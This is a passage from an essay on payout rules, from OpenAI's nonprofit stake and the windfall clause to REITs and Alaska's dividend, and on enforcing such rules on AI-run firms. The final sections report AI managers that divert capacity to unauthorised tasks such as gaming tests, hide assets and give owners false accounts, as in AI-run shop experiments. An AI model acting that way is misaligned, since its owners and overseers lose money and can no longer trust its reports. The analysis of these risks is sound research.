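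If OpenAI becomes extremely valuable, the warrant would narrow the gap between the Foundation's share and what it would have received under the old structure, though probably not by much. For example, if the warrant lets the Foundation buy shares equal to 10% of the company at ten times the 2025 price, and the company reaches $10 trillion, twenty times its 2025 value, the Foundation would pay $500 billion for shares worth $1 trillion. That would raise its total from $2.6 trillion to $3.1 trillion, compared with $9 trillion under the old structure with profit caps totaling $1 trillion.

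The nonprofit's old claim to value above the profit caps was worth more when the company's future was less certain. Suppose OpenAI's expected value is $500 billion and the caps total $1 trillion. If the company has an even chance of ending at $300 billion or $700 billion, the old claim is worthless because neither value exceeds the caps. If it has a 90% chance of ending at $200 billion and a 10% chance of ending at $3.2 trillion, its expected value is still $500 billion, but the old claim is worth $220 billion. The 26% stake that replaced the claim is worth $130 billion in both cases.

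The exchange favours the nonprofit if OpenAI becomes an ordinary large technology company, but costs it a great deal if OpenAI succeeds on the scale it was founded for. In 2019 the company expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and staff. If that forecast is right, the nonprofit gave up most of what it was due.

The best defence of removing the caps is that they might have kept the company small. If OpenAI could have reached a value of only $1 trillion with capped investors but can reach $2 trillion without caps, the nonprofit gets $520 billion, where it would have got nothing if the caps had let investors take the whole $1 trillion. Nobody can observe how much a capped OpenAI would have raised. The nonprofit's old claim also depended on terms that OpenAI had already loosened.

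### The lawsuit and the postponed listing

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued over its move away from its nonprofit origins. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) put the claim at $150 billion. On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had brought his claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment too late, and the judge adopted its verdict two days later. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had broken its founding promise.

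Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary that follows the case into August, reports that Musk had asked for an immediate final judgment so he could appeal, but that the court had not granted one. His remaining claims, mostly about competition, were continuing alongside mediation. If the verdict stands, a donor who suspects a charity is abandoning its purpose has to sue early, possibly before the harm is clear.

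OpenAI filed confidential papers for a stock market listing in June 2026 without setting a date (Wehner (2026), *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). By late October the plan was on hold, and Altman had called a listing in 2026 "ill-advised" (NPR's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026)). Sostav's *OpenAI будет готова к выходу на IPO в 2027 году* reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, thinks it will be ready in 2027. A listing would give the Foundation's stake a public price and make it easier to sell. The Foundation's power to appoint directors comes from its special shares, so it could apparently sell ordinary shares without losing control.

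### The windfall clause

A windfall clause would bind a company to give away part of its profits if AI made them extraordinarily large. The money would go to people who lose their jobs to AI and to other causes that benefit humanity broadly. Six researchers then at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI developed the idea in a short paper (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) and a full report (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), both called *The Windfall Clause*. OpenAI helped fund the report.

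The payout depends on a company's yearly profit before income tax, measured as a share of world output. The table shows the schedule, with dollar amounts for a world output of $120 trillion.

| Slice of profit, as a share of world output | Share of the slice the company gives away | Slice in dollars | Total owed at the top of the slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | Up to $120 billion | $0 |
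| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | $10.8 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | $2.17 trillion |
| Above 10% | 50% | Above $12 trillion | |

O'Keefe and colleagues found only one company, Saudi Aramco, whose profits reached the second slice at the time. Apple's 2018 profit was about 0.06% of world output, so it would have owed nothing. In the paper's main example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, and owes $488 billion, just under 10% of its profit.

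The rate applies to each slice of profit separately, so a company always keeps at least half of any extra dollar and has no reason to hold its profit just below a threshold. But a company with a profit of $1.2 trillion, far above any in history, would give away less than 1% of it. *The Windfall Clause* presents the schedule as illustrative, and someone who worries about concentrated wealth well below that level would want lower thresholds.

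### How the pledge would bind a company

The clause would be a contract between the company and one or more distributors, organisations that would receive the money and spend it. A distributor could sue for a definite sum, much as the widow can when her trustee withholds income. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the pledge would bind the company even if the distributors promised nothing in return, because American courts generally enforce promises to charities. The 1% slice would also help, because a company that had already paid small sums under the clause would struggle to argue later that it never meant to be bound.

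Shareholders might object to a windfall pledge. Delaware law allows corporate donations only if they are reasonable, and its courts have used the tax limit on charitable deductions, 10% of a company's taxable income, as a guide. A company whose profits equaled 5% of world output would owe about 16% of them under the pledge. *The Windfall Clause* argues that courts should judge the pledge by its expected cost on the day the directors sign it, and compares it to share options. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005, when investors valued the company at about $100 million, and he later gained over $5.3 billion from them.

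"The Windfall Clause" estimates that a company with a 1% chance of owing $488 billion every year from 2060 would face an expected cost of $649 million, after discounting future payments by 10% a year. It compares this with the $414 million that the largest corporate donor gave in 2015 (all in 2010 dollars). The comparison understates how cheap the pledge is, because it sets the cost of all future payments against a single year's gifts. But the low cost depends on signing early. If the chance of a windfall rose to 50%, the expected cost would be over $32 billion, and the directors would find the gift harder to justify. According to the paper, a court might even find that making the promise was lawful but that keeping it breached the directors' duty. The paper argues that the court would still let the payment go ahead, because blocking it would hurt beneficiaries who had done nothing wrong.

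### Ways around the clause

O'Keefe and colleagues would count the profits of subsidiaries, so that a company could not hide its windfall in one. They also expect that owners would gain nothing by selling the AI business, because the sale price would count as profit. This argument is weaker against people who leave to start a new company. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI's profit cap did not apply to Anthropic.

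Basing the pledge on profit causes a more immediate problem. Anthropic's listing documents, as reported by NPR, show revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, adjusted operating income of $1.6 billion and an overall loss of nearly $81 billion. A pledge based on overall profit would pay nothing on these figures, yet the company would look profitable if it chose adjusted operating income as the measure. The 2020 report suggests market value as an alternative, since managers who push it down upset their shareholders. A company would then have to pay even in years without profit, though it could pay in shares. The report describes a version where a nonprofit receives new shares once the company's value passes a set level, and the OpenAI Foundation's warrant works in much the same way.

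Governments could instead tax windfall profits, which would be more democratic and harder to evade. *The Windfall Clause* largely accepts this, and would let a well-designed global tax replace the clause. It defends the clause on the grounds that one company can sign it without waiting for a political majority, and that the money could cross borders, while most tax revenue stays in the country that collects it. It also discusses a public fund that would own AI shares directly. A company bound by the clause might lose investors to unbound rivals, and the paper concedes that if no design can avoid this kind of distortion, the project may not be worth pursuing.

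Enforcement would be hardest when the sums were largest, because a company earning over 1% of world output could outspend almost anyone in court. The report proposes that the company pay the distributors' legal fees and let them use any AI that would give the company an edge in litigation.

### Has any company signed?

The 2020 report names no signatory, and *Democratising AI* (2023) still described the clause as a proposal. No company appears to have signed it since. Cost alone does not explain this. Reports suggest that Anthropic could list at up to $2 trillion. A company of that value that earned 5% of it in a year would make $100 billion in profit and still owe nothing under the published schedule. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that companies may also hesitate because signing could look like an admission that they expect to become some of the most powerful in the world, which might attract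 regulators and critics.

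## How the rules eroded, and what made some last

The table compares the nine rules that took effect. It leaves out the windfall clause, which has no record to judge because no company appears to have signed it. In eight of the nine cases, beneficiaries lose when the steward pays too little, but in Norway they lose when the government withdraws too much.

| Rule | Payout base | Rate | Payee | Enforcer | Ways out | Years in force | Received, against the promise |
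|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US property trusts (REITs) | Taxable income | 90%, for a time 95% | Shareholders | Tax authority | Payment in shares; leaving the regime | Since 1960 | Usually all taxable income, but at times as little as 10% of the dividend in cash |
| Brazil's compulsory dividend | Adjusted profit | Set in bylaws, usually 25% | Shareholders | Courts, securities regulator | Reserves; waiver for financial difficulty; low rate at listing | Since 1976 | 42% of payers fell short in 2005–09, before legal adjustments |
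| All-income family trust | Interest, dividends, rent | 100% | Named beneficiary | Court | Low-dividend investments; counting income as capital | Beneficiary's lifetime | All the income, as the trustee defines it |
| US private foundations | Market value of investments | 5%, at first higher | Charities the trustees choose | Tax authority | Overheads; donor-advised funds; paying a year late | Since 1969 | Median of 5.7% in 2022 |
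| Dutch East India Company | Cash from cargoes | Pay out once 5% was in cash | Shareholders | States General | Payment in spices; state waiver | 1602–22 (first charter) | Nothing until about 1610, then 200% of the stake |
| US surtax on retained profits | Profit the company kept | 7–27% tax | Shareholders | Treasury | Paying the tax | 1936–39 | Dividends rose, but no set sum was due |
| Alaska's dividend formula | Five years' fund income | 10.5% of the total | Every resident | Voters | Veto; smaller yearly vote | Followed 1982–2015 | About half in 2016, 26% in 2025 |
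| Norway's fiscal rule | Market value of the fund | At most 3% over time, at first 4% | State budget | Voters, rival parties | Crisis spending | Since 2001 | Withdrawals of about 2.7% lately |
| OpenAI's profit cap | Investors' returns | Everything above the cap | The nonprofit | Nonprofit's board, state attorneys general | Reinvestment; looser caps | 2019–25 | No surplus, then 26% of the shares |

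### Lawful ways to pay less

Of these nine rules, only the Dutch charter failed mainly because the stewards broke it. The others weakened through lawful means, often while the stated percentage stayed the same.

In 1981, Congress narrowed the base used to calculate foundations' required payouts. The rate stayed at 5%, but a foundation with a high income could owe over a quarter less. A manager can sometimes narrow the base without anyone's permission. For example, the trustee of a trust that must pay out all its income can swap high-yielding bonds for shares that pay small dividends.

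The Dutch directors changed the form of payment when they offered mace and nutmeg at the company's own official prices. American property trusts have similarly paid in their own shares, but on better terms for the recipient. The IRS (2017) requires the trust to value the shares at a recent market price, taken from a period of at most two weeks close to the payment date. A shareholder who wants cash can then sell at roughly the price the trust used, which a merchant with surplus mace could not do.

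The IRS also relaxed the payout rule in a crisis by cutting the minimum cash portion of share dividends to 10%. Few trusts used this relief the first time. In *Elective Stock Dividends and REITs* (2014), Devos, Spieler and Tsang counted only 17, with cash flows similar to those of trusts that kept paying in cash. They concluded that a cash shortage was probably not the main reason for paying in shares. That seems a little too strong, because the same trusts tended to have large loans about to fall due, and a trust with ordinary rents can still run short of cash when it has to repay a loan. Some trusts also took less relief than the IRS allowed. According to Nareit's *Accounting for Certain Stock Dividends* (2009), Vornado capped the cash in a 95-cent dividend at 40%, or 38 cents, when it could have set the cap at 9.5 cents.

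Foundations can change the payee by giving to donor-advised funds instead of working charities, though the sums have been small so far.

In 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court reinterpreted the state's dividend rule, letting legislators pay less with no end date. The court cites a warning from June 1976, before the dividend existed, in which the state's attorney general, Avrum Gross, told Governor Hammond that the fund's income could apparently go only to the general fund or back into the fund. Legislators have kept paying less in better times. They began 2026 expecting a $500 million deficit, and after high oil prices erased it, the Senate's draft budget still offered $1,000 plus $150 for energy costs, according to KTOO's *Alaska Senate approves $13.9 billion draft state budget and $1,150 payments* (2026). Petersburg Pilot's *PFD plus energy rebate confirmed at $1,702, direct deposits on Oct.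 3* (2024) reports that legislators and the governor had been unable to agree on a replacement formula.

Congress repealed the surtax on retained profits after three years. OpenAI left its regime when it exchanged the profit cap for ordinary shares. A Brazilian company can't leave its payout rule so openly, but it can choose a nominal rate when it first lists. *Parecer SEI Nº 13665/2022/ME* (2022), an opinion by Brazil's economy ministry, names three companies whose bylaws promised 0.001% of profit: OSX Brasil, Petro Rio and Enauta. On a profit of 100 million reais, that is 1,000 reais for all shareholders combined.

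A count of breaches would miss nearly all of this erosion. Martins found no disciplinary case over dividends in his Brazilian sample, although many companies paid a smaller share of profit than their bylaws specified. In his chapter *Regras de Dividendo Mínimo Obrigatório*, he also reports finding no company that used the contingency reserve between 1994 and 2009. The legal reserve explains only small shortfalls, so the larger ones must have come from past losses, other exceptions such as the waiver for financial difficulty, or breaches that nobody challenged. His figures can't show how much each contributed.

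Measuring payments against the headline percentage is the opposite mistake, because it treats a gap that was part of the original design as erosion, when only later changes count. A property trust that pays out 56% of its cash flow because of depreciation is still giving its shareholders what Congress promised them in 1960.

### Four explanations for rules that lasted

None of the nine payout rules is written into a constitution, so it is hard to test whether that would make them last. Alaska comes closest to a test, because the same legislators control both the principal and the earnings of one fund. They have not touched the principal, which the constitution protects, but they have cut the dividend paid from the unprotected earnings by up to three-quarters. This is fairly good evidence that constitutional protection works, although inflation still erodes the principal when legislators decline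 to top it up.

The constitution also caused the dividend's trouble, because its ban on dedicated revenue defeated the formula in court. An amendment would need to contain the actual numbers. The Juneau Empire describes a proposal to guarantee dividends under a formula in state law, but if that formula stayed in ordinary law, a later majority might rewrite it.

Other explanations for why some rules lasted are that beneficiaries can sue, that breaking the rule costs more in tax than obeying it, or that the steward gains from complying. The table shows how well each explanation fits the nine cases.

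| Rule | Can beneficiaries sue for the money? | Does breaking it cost more in tax than obeying? | Does the steward gain by complying? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REITs | Not under the tax code | Yes | Yes | Lasted |
| Brazil | Yes | No | Partly | Lasted, with many exceptions |
| All-income trust | Yes | No | No | Lasted, with more discretion since 1997 |
| Foundations | No | Yes | No | Lasted, at a lower rate |
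| Dutch charter | No | No | No | Ignored |
| 1936 surtax | No | For most companies | No | Repealed |
| Alaska | No, after 2017 | No | Until oil revenue fell | Abandoned in 2016 |
| Norway | No | No | Partly, while the fund grows | Lasted |
| OpenAI | No | No | No | Dropped |

Payout rules can last without a right to sue, as they have for REITs, foundations and Norway. A right to sue protects a beneficiary when a steward doesn't pay what the rule requires, but it protects her much less when the rule itself changes. The widow could always sue for her trust's income, but state legislatures still let her trustee reclassify it.

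Tax penalties have a similar limit. While the surtax existed, most companies paid out enough to avoid its higher rates, but Congress repealed it anyway. So penalties seem to explain why stewards obey a rule each year, but not why the rule lasts for decades.

### Why REITs lasted and Alaska's formula failed

The best explanation for this pair is that stewards keep a rule when complying benefits them. In both 2015 and 2016, no one could successfully sue for Alaska's dividend, no tax punished a smaller payment, and the constitution was the same. The dividend's legal status therefore can't explain the change in 2016, but the cost of complying can. For over thirty years, legislators could pay the formula dividend, take the credit and still fund schools from oil revenue. When oil revenue collapsed, every dollar of dividend had to come out of something else.

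A real estate investment trust (REIT) that keeps its profits loses a tax exemption now worth up to 21 cents on each dollar of income, and probably a good deal of its share price. The exemption also gives its managers a reason to defend the REIT rules in Washington, which they do through a trade association. Nobody had a comparable reason to defend the surtax of 1936, which taxed companies that kept their profits but gave nothing to those that paid them out.

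But the same trade association asked the IRS for the looser cash rules of 2017, 2020 and 2021. Stewards who benefit from a rule will lobby both to keep it and to loosen it, so the lobbying that preserves the REIT rule also erodes it. The explanation also implies that the rule depends on the corporate tax. If Congress cut that tax to almost nothing, a property company would lose little by keeping its profits, and the 90% rule could remain law with few companies bothering to qualify.

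Brazilian law gives managers a smaller incentive of this type. A company whose bylaws promise shareholders at least 25% of profit may also give its managers a share of the profit, up to their yearly pay or 10% of profits, whichever is lower. If a company earns 100 million reais and pays its managers 6 million, they can receive up to another 6 million, but only for a year in which shareholders get their compulsory dividend. The Ministério da Economia suspects that this helps explain why about 89% of listed companies promise exactly 25%, although the law would let new entrants promise far less. This is plausible, but the ministry doesn't test it. Legal opinion differs on whether managers can receive such bonuses when the dividend is lower, and the companies that promise 0.001% pay their managers in other ways. Non-voting preferred shares can also push a company towards 25%, since a 25% dividend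 is one of the privileges that qualify them for trading.

Some payout rules have lasted even though the stewards who must follow them gain nothing by paying out, probably because those stewards can't change the rules. A trustee gains nothing by paying the widow, and may lose a little if his fee rises with the size of the trust. Foundation trustees who want their endowment to last forever would mostly prefer a lower minimum, but Congress sets it and gives up nothing when a foundation pays out. In Alaska, by contrast, the legislature both manages the money and writes the rule, and the people who controlled OpenAI could renegotiate its cap, subject to oversight by two attorneys general. Who can change a rule therefore matters as much as who must follow it. But a separate rule-maker may have its own use for the money. The States General was separate from the Dutch directors, but it wanted the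 money spent on a war.

Norway fits none of the explanations well, since no constitution, court or tax enforces its 3% rule. Compliance has been easy so far because the fund has grown so fast. Alaska was in roughly the same position before oil prices fell. The OECD projects that the Norwegian fund will peak in 2033, so a comparable test might come around then if the forecast is about right.

### How far nine cases can be trusted

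With nine cases and four explanations to choose from, it is easy to find an explanation that fits. "The steward gains" is especially easy to stretch, because one can nearly always find some benefit after the fact. It would be more convincing if it predicted outcomes, and it has one small success. Alaska's dividend rose to $3,284 in 2022, when oil money was plentiful. The 2026 oil windfall produced a much smaller increase, but complying was still expensive, because the formula amount would have cost about $1.6 billion more than the $1,200 legislators settled on.

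The surviving rules may also have lasted because they require little. According to Withum's *REIT Distribution Requirements*, most REITs distribute more than they must. The typical foundation and many Brazilian companies also exceed their minimum, and Norway has lately stayed under its ceiling. A rule that most stewards would satisfy anyway provokes little opposition. It can still be useful because it binds the stewards who would otherwise pay least, whom beneficiaries have most reason to fear. But its survival doesn't show that a more demanding rule would last as long.

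Including the Dutch charter and the surtax only partly corrects for survivor bias, since promises that a board quietly dropped after a few years leave little trace. The rules that have survived so far could still fail. In 2015 Alaska's formula had been running longer than Norway's rule has now, and anyone listing successful payout rules that year would have included it.

The rules also had different goals. Congress wanted REIT income taxed in shareholders' hands, so a taxable dividend paid in shares fully meets that goal, even if a retiree who needed the cash sees it as a broken promise. A decade without payouts would be a success for Norway's rule but a failure for Alaska's dividend.

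It is hard to say what beneficiaries would have received with no rule, because the answer depends heavily on which companies one counts. Ministério da Economia cites Fama and French's finding that the proportion of American companies paying cash dividends fell from 66.5% in 1978 to 20.8% in 1999, partly because the mix of listed companies changed. Brazil's leaky rule looks good by comparison, but in Martins's comparison for 2005–09, American companies were more likely than Brazilian ones to pay a dividend.

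### Is bending a weakness?

Defenders of these exceptions would argue that the rules still exist because of them. The 1936 surtax gave little relief to companies with debts to repay or old losses to make up, and business opposition became overwhelming in the first recession. The more flexible REIT rule kept its 90% requirement through the financial crisis and the pandemic. Investors may even prefer a flexible rule. Devos and colleagues found that share prices rose by more than the market would explain around announcements of share dividends. Shareholders may have been relieved that the trust wouldn't have to sell buildings cheaply, though some may have feared a worse announcement.

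Brazil's investors made much the same argument in 2022, when the economy ministry proposed letting companies set a dividend of zero in their bylaws. Ministério da Economia's *Relatório Tomada de Subsídios Seae 02/22 sobre Flexibilização do Dividendo Obrigatório* (2022) summarises the replies. The associations of investors and market analysts, and the country's corporate governance institute, wanted to keep the compulsory dividend, but they defended it by pointing to its loopholes. They argued that it does not hold companies back because the law already allows so much flexibility, including new provisions for paying less. The association of listed companies favoured the change and saw only one real exception in the law, for protecting a company's financial health. Each side had a reason to describe the law as it did.

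The reply is right about whether rules survive but is less informative about what beneficiaries receive. Alaska has the most flexible arrangement and has paid a dividend every year since 1982, so its rule never failed by the standard of survival, but in 2025 residents received 26% of the formula amount.

An important difference among the exceptions is whether they expire. The IRS, an outside body, granted REITs their 10% cash minimum and set an end date each time. Brazilian managers grant themselves the waiver for financial difficulty, which invites abuse, but the company normally still owes the money. Alaska's legislature decides for itself, needs no emergency, sets no end date and owes nothing afterwards. A rule could allow temporary exceptions by having an outside body grant waivers for a fixed period, with the unpaid amount remaining due. None of the nine rules combines these features.

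## Could a payout rule be enforced on a firm run by AI?

A court can already order an AI-run firm to pay its owners, because humans are still legally in charge of it. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, point out that Delaware law requires company directors to be natural persons. Directors who let an AI system choose products, prices and suppliers remain legally responsible for the company, so shareholders can sue over a missing dividend as they could at any other firm.

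It is harder to tell whether a dividend is the right size. If the rule applies to profit, the answer depends on what the AI system did with the firm's resources before anyone calculated the profit.

### A company designed for AI managers

Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal form called the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. Humans would own it, a registry would record who they are, and AI systems would run it. Like an ordinary company, an A-corp could own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Owners would normally risk only what they invested.

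An A-corp would act only through a digital certificate, a cryptographic key that others can check against the registry. The owner would give the key to an AI manager, which could issue narrower permissions to other AI systems. One might be allowed to read the firm's emails, and another to spend up to $100. A bank would check the signature and the limit before it moved any money. Anything an AI system did with a valid key would count as the company's act, so an A-corp could not excuse a missed dividend by blaming one of its AI systems.

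The owners would have no human director to vote out or sue, so they would depend on penalties against the company. Penalties on property trusts and foundations take money from the people the rule is meant to help. A court could avoid this by ordering the company to pay its owners the missing dividend with interest, which would take resources away from the AI manager.

### Why an AI manager might not want to pay

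Arbel and colleagues expect AI managers to respond to legal penalties because an AI system needs resources for almost any goal it pursues, above all the computing power it runs on. AI managers would therefore guard the company's assets, and courts could deter wrongdoing by threatening to take those assets away. The argument requires only that AI systems behave as if they were pursuing goals, not that they feel fear or desire.

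A payout rule takes the same resources away every year, even from a manager that has done nothing wrong. Jensen's oil executives had a similar reason to keep cash, but an executive who had to give it up could still run the company afterward, while an AI manager might have less computing power to think with.

Large payouts could also weaken the legal threat. Suppose a manager is considering a shortcut that would earn 5 but has a 10% chance of costing the company 80 in damages. If the company holds 100, the expected loss is 8 and the shortcut isn't worth taking. If the company has paid out most of its past profits and holds only 30, it can lose at most 30, so the expected loss is 3 and the shortcut is worth taking. Anyone the company injures would recover at most 30.

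Arbel and colleagues argue that an AI system that can build up assets lawfully has less reason to acquire them in secret. By that logic, a rule that leaves the manager little to build up gives it more reason to act in secret, for example by moving some of the firm's business outside the registered company.

They recognise part of this problem in a footnote, where they note that an owner whose aims differ from the AI's might take all the company's assets as dividends and wind it up. They reply that the owner of a successful A-corp may prefer to pay its AI managers a salary by letting them use some of the assets for their own goals. This salary would reduce the payout base, as an outside manager's fee does at a property trust. They also expect managers to pay subordinate AI systems this way, including some whose goals conflict with the company's. An auditor would then have to distinguish computing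 power that an AI system had received as pay from computing power it had taken without permission.

The power to wind up a company is most useful to a single owner. Thousands of small shareholders would struggle to agree to use it, and they are the people most likely to need a payout rule. A rule with a floor and a ceiling might suit them better. If an A-corp had to pay out at least 80% of its profit but never more than 90%, the manager could count on keeping at least a tenth. The owners would give up the right to take everything, which would be a loss if they came to distrust the manager.

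### A model of an agent with two goals

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models more precisely what an AI manager might do with a firm's resources. In his model, a firm's owner delegates computing capacity to an AI agent, which divides it between productive work and an unauthorised task. For example, an agent that should be writing software might use some of its capacity to pass the tests without making the software work.

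The agent values the firm's profit and also a score from the unauthorised task. It chooses how much capacity to divert so as to maximise

J = m(X) × Π(A − b) + f(b)

Here A is the firm's total capacity and b is the amount the agent diverts. Π(A − b) is the profit from the remaining capacity, and f(b) is the score, which rises by less with each extra unit diverted. X is the total diversion across all firms. Pinter assumes that more diversion makes an economy-wide loss more likely, and m(X) is the share of profit that people can expect to keep after allowing for that loss.

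The agent keeps diverting capacity until diverting one more unit would reduce expected profit by as much as it would raise the score. The owner knows what the agent values but can't control how it uses the capacity.

Markets limit diversion to some extent. When agents across the economy divert more, firms have less useful computing power for their workers and want fewer of them. Wages fall, which makes the remaining productive work more profitable and gives agents more reason to return to it. Pinter finds that if the risk of an economy-wide loss is fixed, there is a single stable level of diversion.

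The discipline weakens if the risk of loss rises with diversion. The loss reduces profits but doesn't affect the agent's score, so an agent that expects a loss cares less about profit and diverts more. Expectations can then be self-fulfilling. Pinter's main example has three equilibria, in which agents divert about 3%, 35% or 87% of capacity. The middle one is unstable, because small errors in agents' expectations would push the economy towards one of the others.

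### Full compliance and a smaller cheque

Pinter's model contains no payout rule. The present author added one for these calculations, which use the parameter values from Pinter's example. Output without diversion is set at 100, and wages take 40% of output, leaving 60% as profit.

| Capacity the agent diverts | Output | Profit | Payment under a 90% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 60.0 | 54.0 |
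| 3% | 99.4 | 59.6 | 53.7 |
| 35% | 91.7 | 55.0 | 49.5 |
| 87% | 66.5 | 39.9 | 35.9 |

The firm obeys the rule in every row. Its accounts can be accurate, because the agent took the capacity before it could produce any profit to report. The payments also give the owners little warning. An agent that diverts more than a third of the firm's capacity reduces them by only 8%, which the owners could easily mistake for the effect of an ordinary bad year.

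The table shows payments before any economy-wide loss. In Pinter's example, that loss destroys 99% of income, because he chose extreme values to show that several equilibria are possible. With 87% diversion the loss is almost certain, so the owners would probably receive next to nothing.

The effect of the rule on the agent's behaviour depends on why the agent values profit. In Pinter's formula, it doesn't matter to the agent who receives the money, so a payout rule doesn't change its choice. But he suggests that an agent might value the business because revenue pays for its computing power. Such an agent would care mainly about the profit that stays in the firm. If a 90% rule applied to every firm, its objective would become

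J = m(X) × 0.1 × Π(A − b) + f(b)

With the same parameters and no risk of an economy-wide loss, diversion would rise from 1.4% of capacity to 53%, and the payment would fall from about 54 to about 46. The rule would make productive work worth a tenth as much to the agent without changing the value of the unauthorised task.

Payouts can also reduce diversion, because if the firm pays out its profit instead of buying more capacity, the agent has less to divert. Under Pinter's formulas, with the loss risk held fixed, the agent diverts about a tenth of each added unit of capacity in the 3% equilibrium and over a third in the 35% equilibrium. Payouts therefore seem likely to help if the agent cares about the firm's total profit, but could do considerable harm if it cares only about what the firm keeps. Developers can't yet reliably tell which goals an AI system has learned.

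Nobody knows how large these numbers would be. Pinter asked four AI models, three times each, for plausible values for a hypothetical group of 10,000 software firms. Their central estimates imply diversion of between 1.0% and 6.6% of capacity and only one equilibrium. With the production values used in the table, diversion of 6.6% would reduce the owners' payment by 1.4%. This is weak evidence, since AI models were estimating how far AI agents would misbehave, and the amount of diversion was largely an input they supplied. In two of the 36 more detailed scenarios the models gave, the probability of an economy-wide loss was about 68% and 83%.

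### What AI agents have done with a business

In experiments, AI-run shops have made many expensive mistakes but done little that clearly counts as diversion. Pinter doesn't count a failed attempt at useful work as diversion, though it still loses the owner money.

In 2025 Anthropic let a version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop lost money, partly because employees talked the agent into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. The agent also claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. After this phase, Anthropic wrote that "we would not hire Claudius". Newer models and tools later made the business profitable, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, but customers could still manipulate the agent, and it still made legal errors. Another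 vending trial, which The Wall Street Journal reported on, ended more than $1,000 in the red, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*.

In 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests autonomous AI systems, opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna. According to Blooloop, humans signed the three-year lease, and the agent received a corporate credit card, a phone number, email and access to the security cameras. Luna chose the products and prices and hired the staff. Resident's *When AI Runs a Store and Reality Rewrites the Rules* (2026) reports a budget of $100,000. An early account, *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store*, reported revenue of only $2,000 up to that point.

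A shop with rent and wages to pay can hardly have made a profit on that revenue, so a 90% rule would have required no payment. The rule also would not have stopped the agent from spending the owner's original investment, which is how most of the money was lost in the loss-making experiments.

Agents have also tied up money in goods they couldn't use or sell. One example, from Andon Market, is in the title of Bloomberg Law's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Willison (2026) reports that the agent at Andon Labs' café in Stockholm ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Unsold stock can leave a firm unable to pay even when its accounts show a profit. A shop that buys candles for 100 and sells half of them for 80 has made a profit of 30, before other costs. If the manager spends all 80 on more candles,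 the shop has no cash to pay a dividend of 27.

In one run of *Vending-Bench* (2025), an early simulation, an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet couldn't restock its vending machine, concluded that the business had failed and emailed a notice of closure. When charges continued, it complained about "unauthorized fees after business termination". An agent that believes its business has closed might well stop paying the owners too.

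A newer simulation shows how a reasonable target can work against payouts. *AutoVend* (2026) gives an agent 40,000 in cash and 20 vending machines to run for 180 days. The agent must maximise net assets, meaning cash plus the cost of unexpired stock. The test has no dividends, but if an owner added them, every 1,000 paid out would lower the agent's score by 1,000. Even if the score included dividends, the agent would do better to pay late, because it could use the money to buy and sell more stock in the meantime.

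Owners also can't rely on what an agent tells them. According to PYMNTS, Luna told a reporter that Andon Market sold tea, which it didn't, and claimed to have signed the lease. The voice model Luna used is fast but easily confused, so these may have been errors rather than attempts to deceive. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) describes the incident more harshly, but an AI system wrote that summary.

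None of these experiments seems to have required the agent to pay its owner regularly, so they offer no direct evidence on whether an AI manager would obey a payout rule. Most of the businesses were tiny, and the agents improved quickly. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson said earlier vending agents kept buying because they didn't understand how close they were to bankruptcy, whereas Luna has a better grasp of how much money it has.

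### A payout base that is harder to shrink

A rule based on revenue would stop a manager from reducing the payment by inflating the firm's expenses. Suppose a firm has revenue of 100 and necessary costs of 80. A rule requiring 90% of profit would require a payment of 18. If the manager adds 10 of unnecessary costs, that payment falls to 9. A rule requiring 18% of revenue would still require 18, but the firm would have only 10 left to pay it with, so the owners would at least learn that something was wrong.

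But a payout rule based on revenue gives no protection if the agent diverts capacity before the firm has produced anything. In Pinter's model, profit is a constant share of output, so diversion reduces both by the same percentage. A rule requiring the firm to pay out 54% of revenue would produce the same payments as those in the table. An agent can also reduce revenue by charging too little, as Anthropic's shopkeeper did with the tungsten cubes. A single rate can't suit every business, because paying out 18% of revenue would ruin a supermarket that keeps 3% of its sales as profit.

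If the firm were private, a payout rule based on market value would need an estimate of that value, which would probably depend on records that the AI manager keeps. Publicly traded shares have an independent price, but it falls when investors start to suspect that money is being diverted. A firm that must pay out 5% of its market value would then owe less just when its owners had the most reason to want their money out.

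A third possibility is to charge for all the computing power the manager controls, however it is used. Suppose the firm in the table must pay a fixed 54 for its whole capacity. If the agent diverts 35%, the firm still owes 54 out of a profit of 55.0. It keeps 1.0, compared with 5.5 under the profit-based rule, so the manager bears the whole loss from the diversion. Because the payment doesn't rise with profit, an agent that cares only about retained profit would keep the full benefit of productive work. In the extended model without the loss risk, it would therefore divert 1.4% of capacity again instead of 53%.

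Like Jensen's debt, a fixed charge can bankrupt an honest firm in a bad year. At 87% diversion, the firm in the table earns 39.9 and can't pay the charge of 54. A manager could also evade the charge by renting capacity through another company or buying finished work from an outside AI service, which would appear in the accounts as an ordinary purchase. The rate would need frequent revision because newer chips do more work for the same money.

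### Payment at the bank

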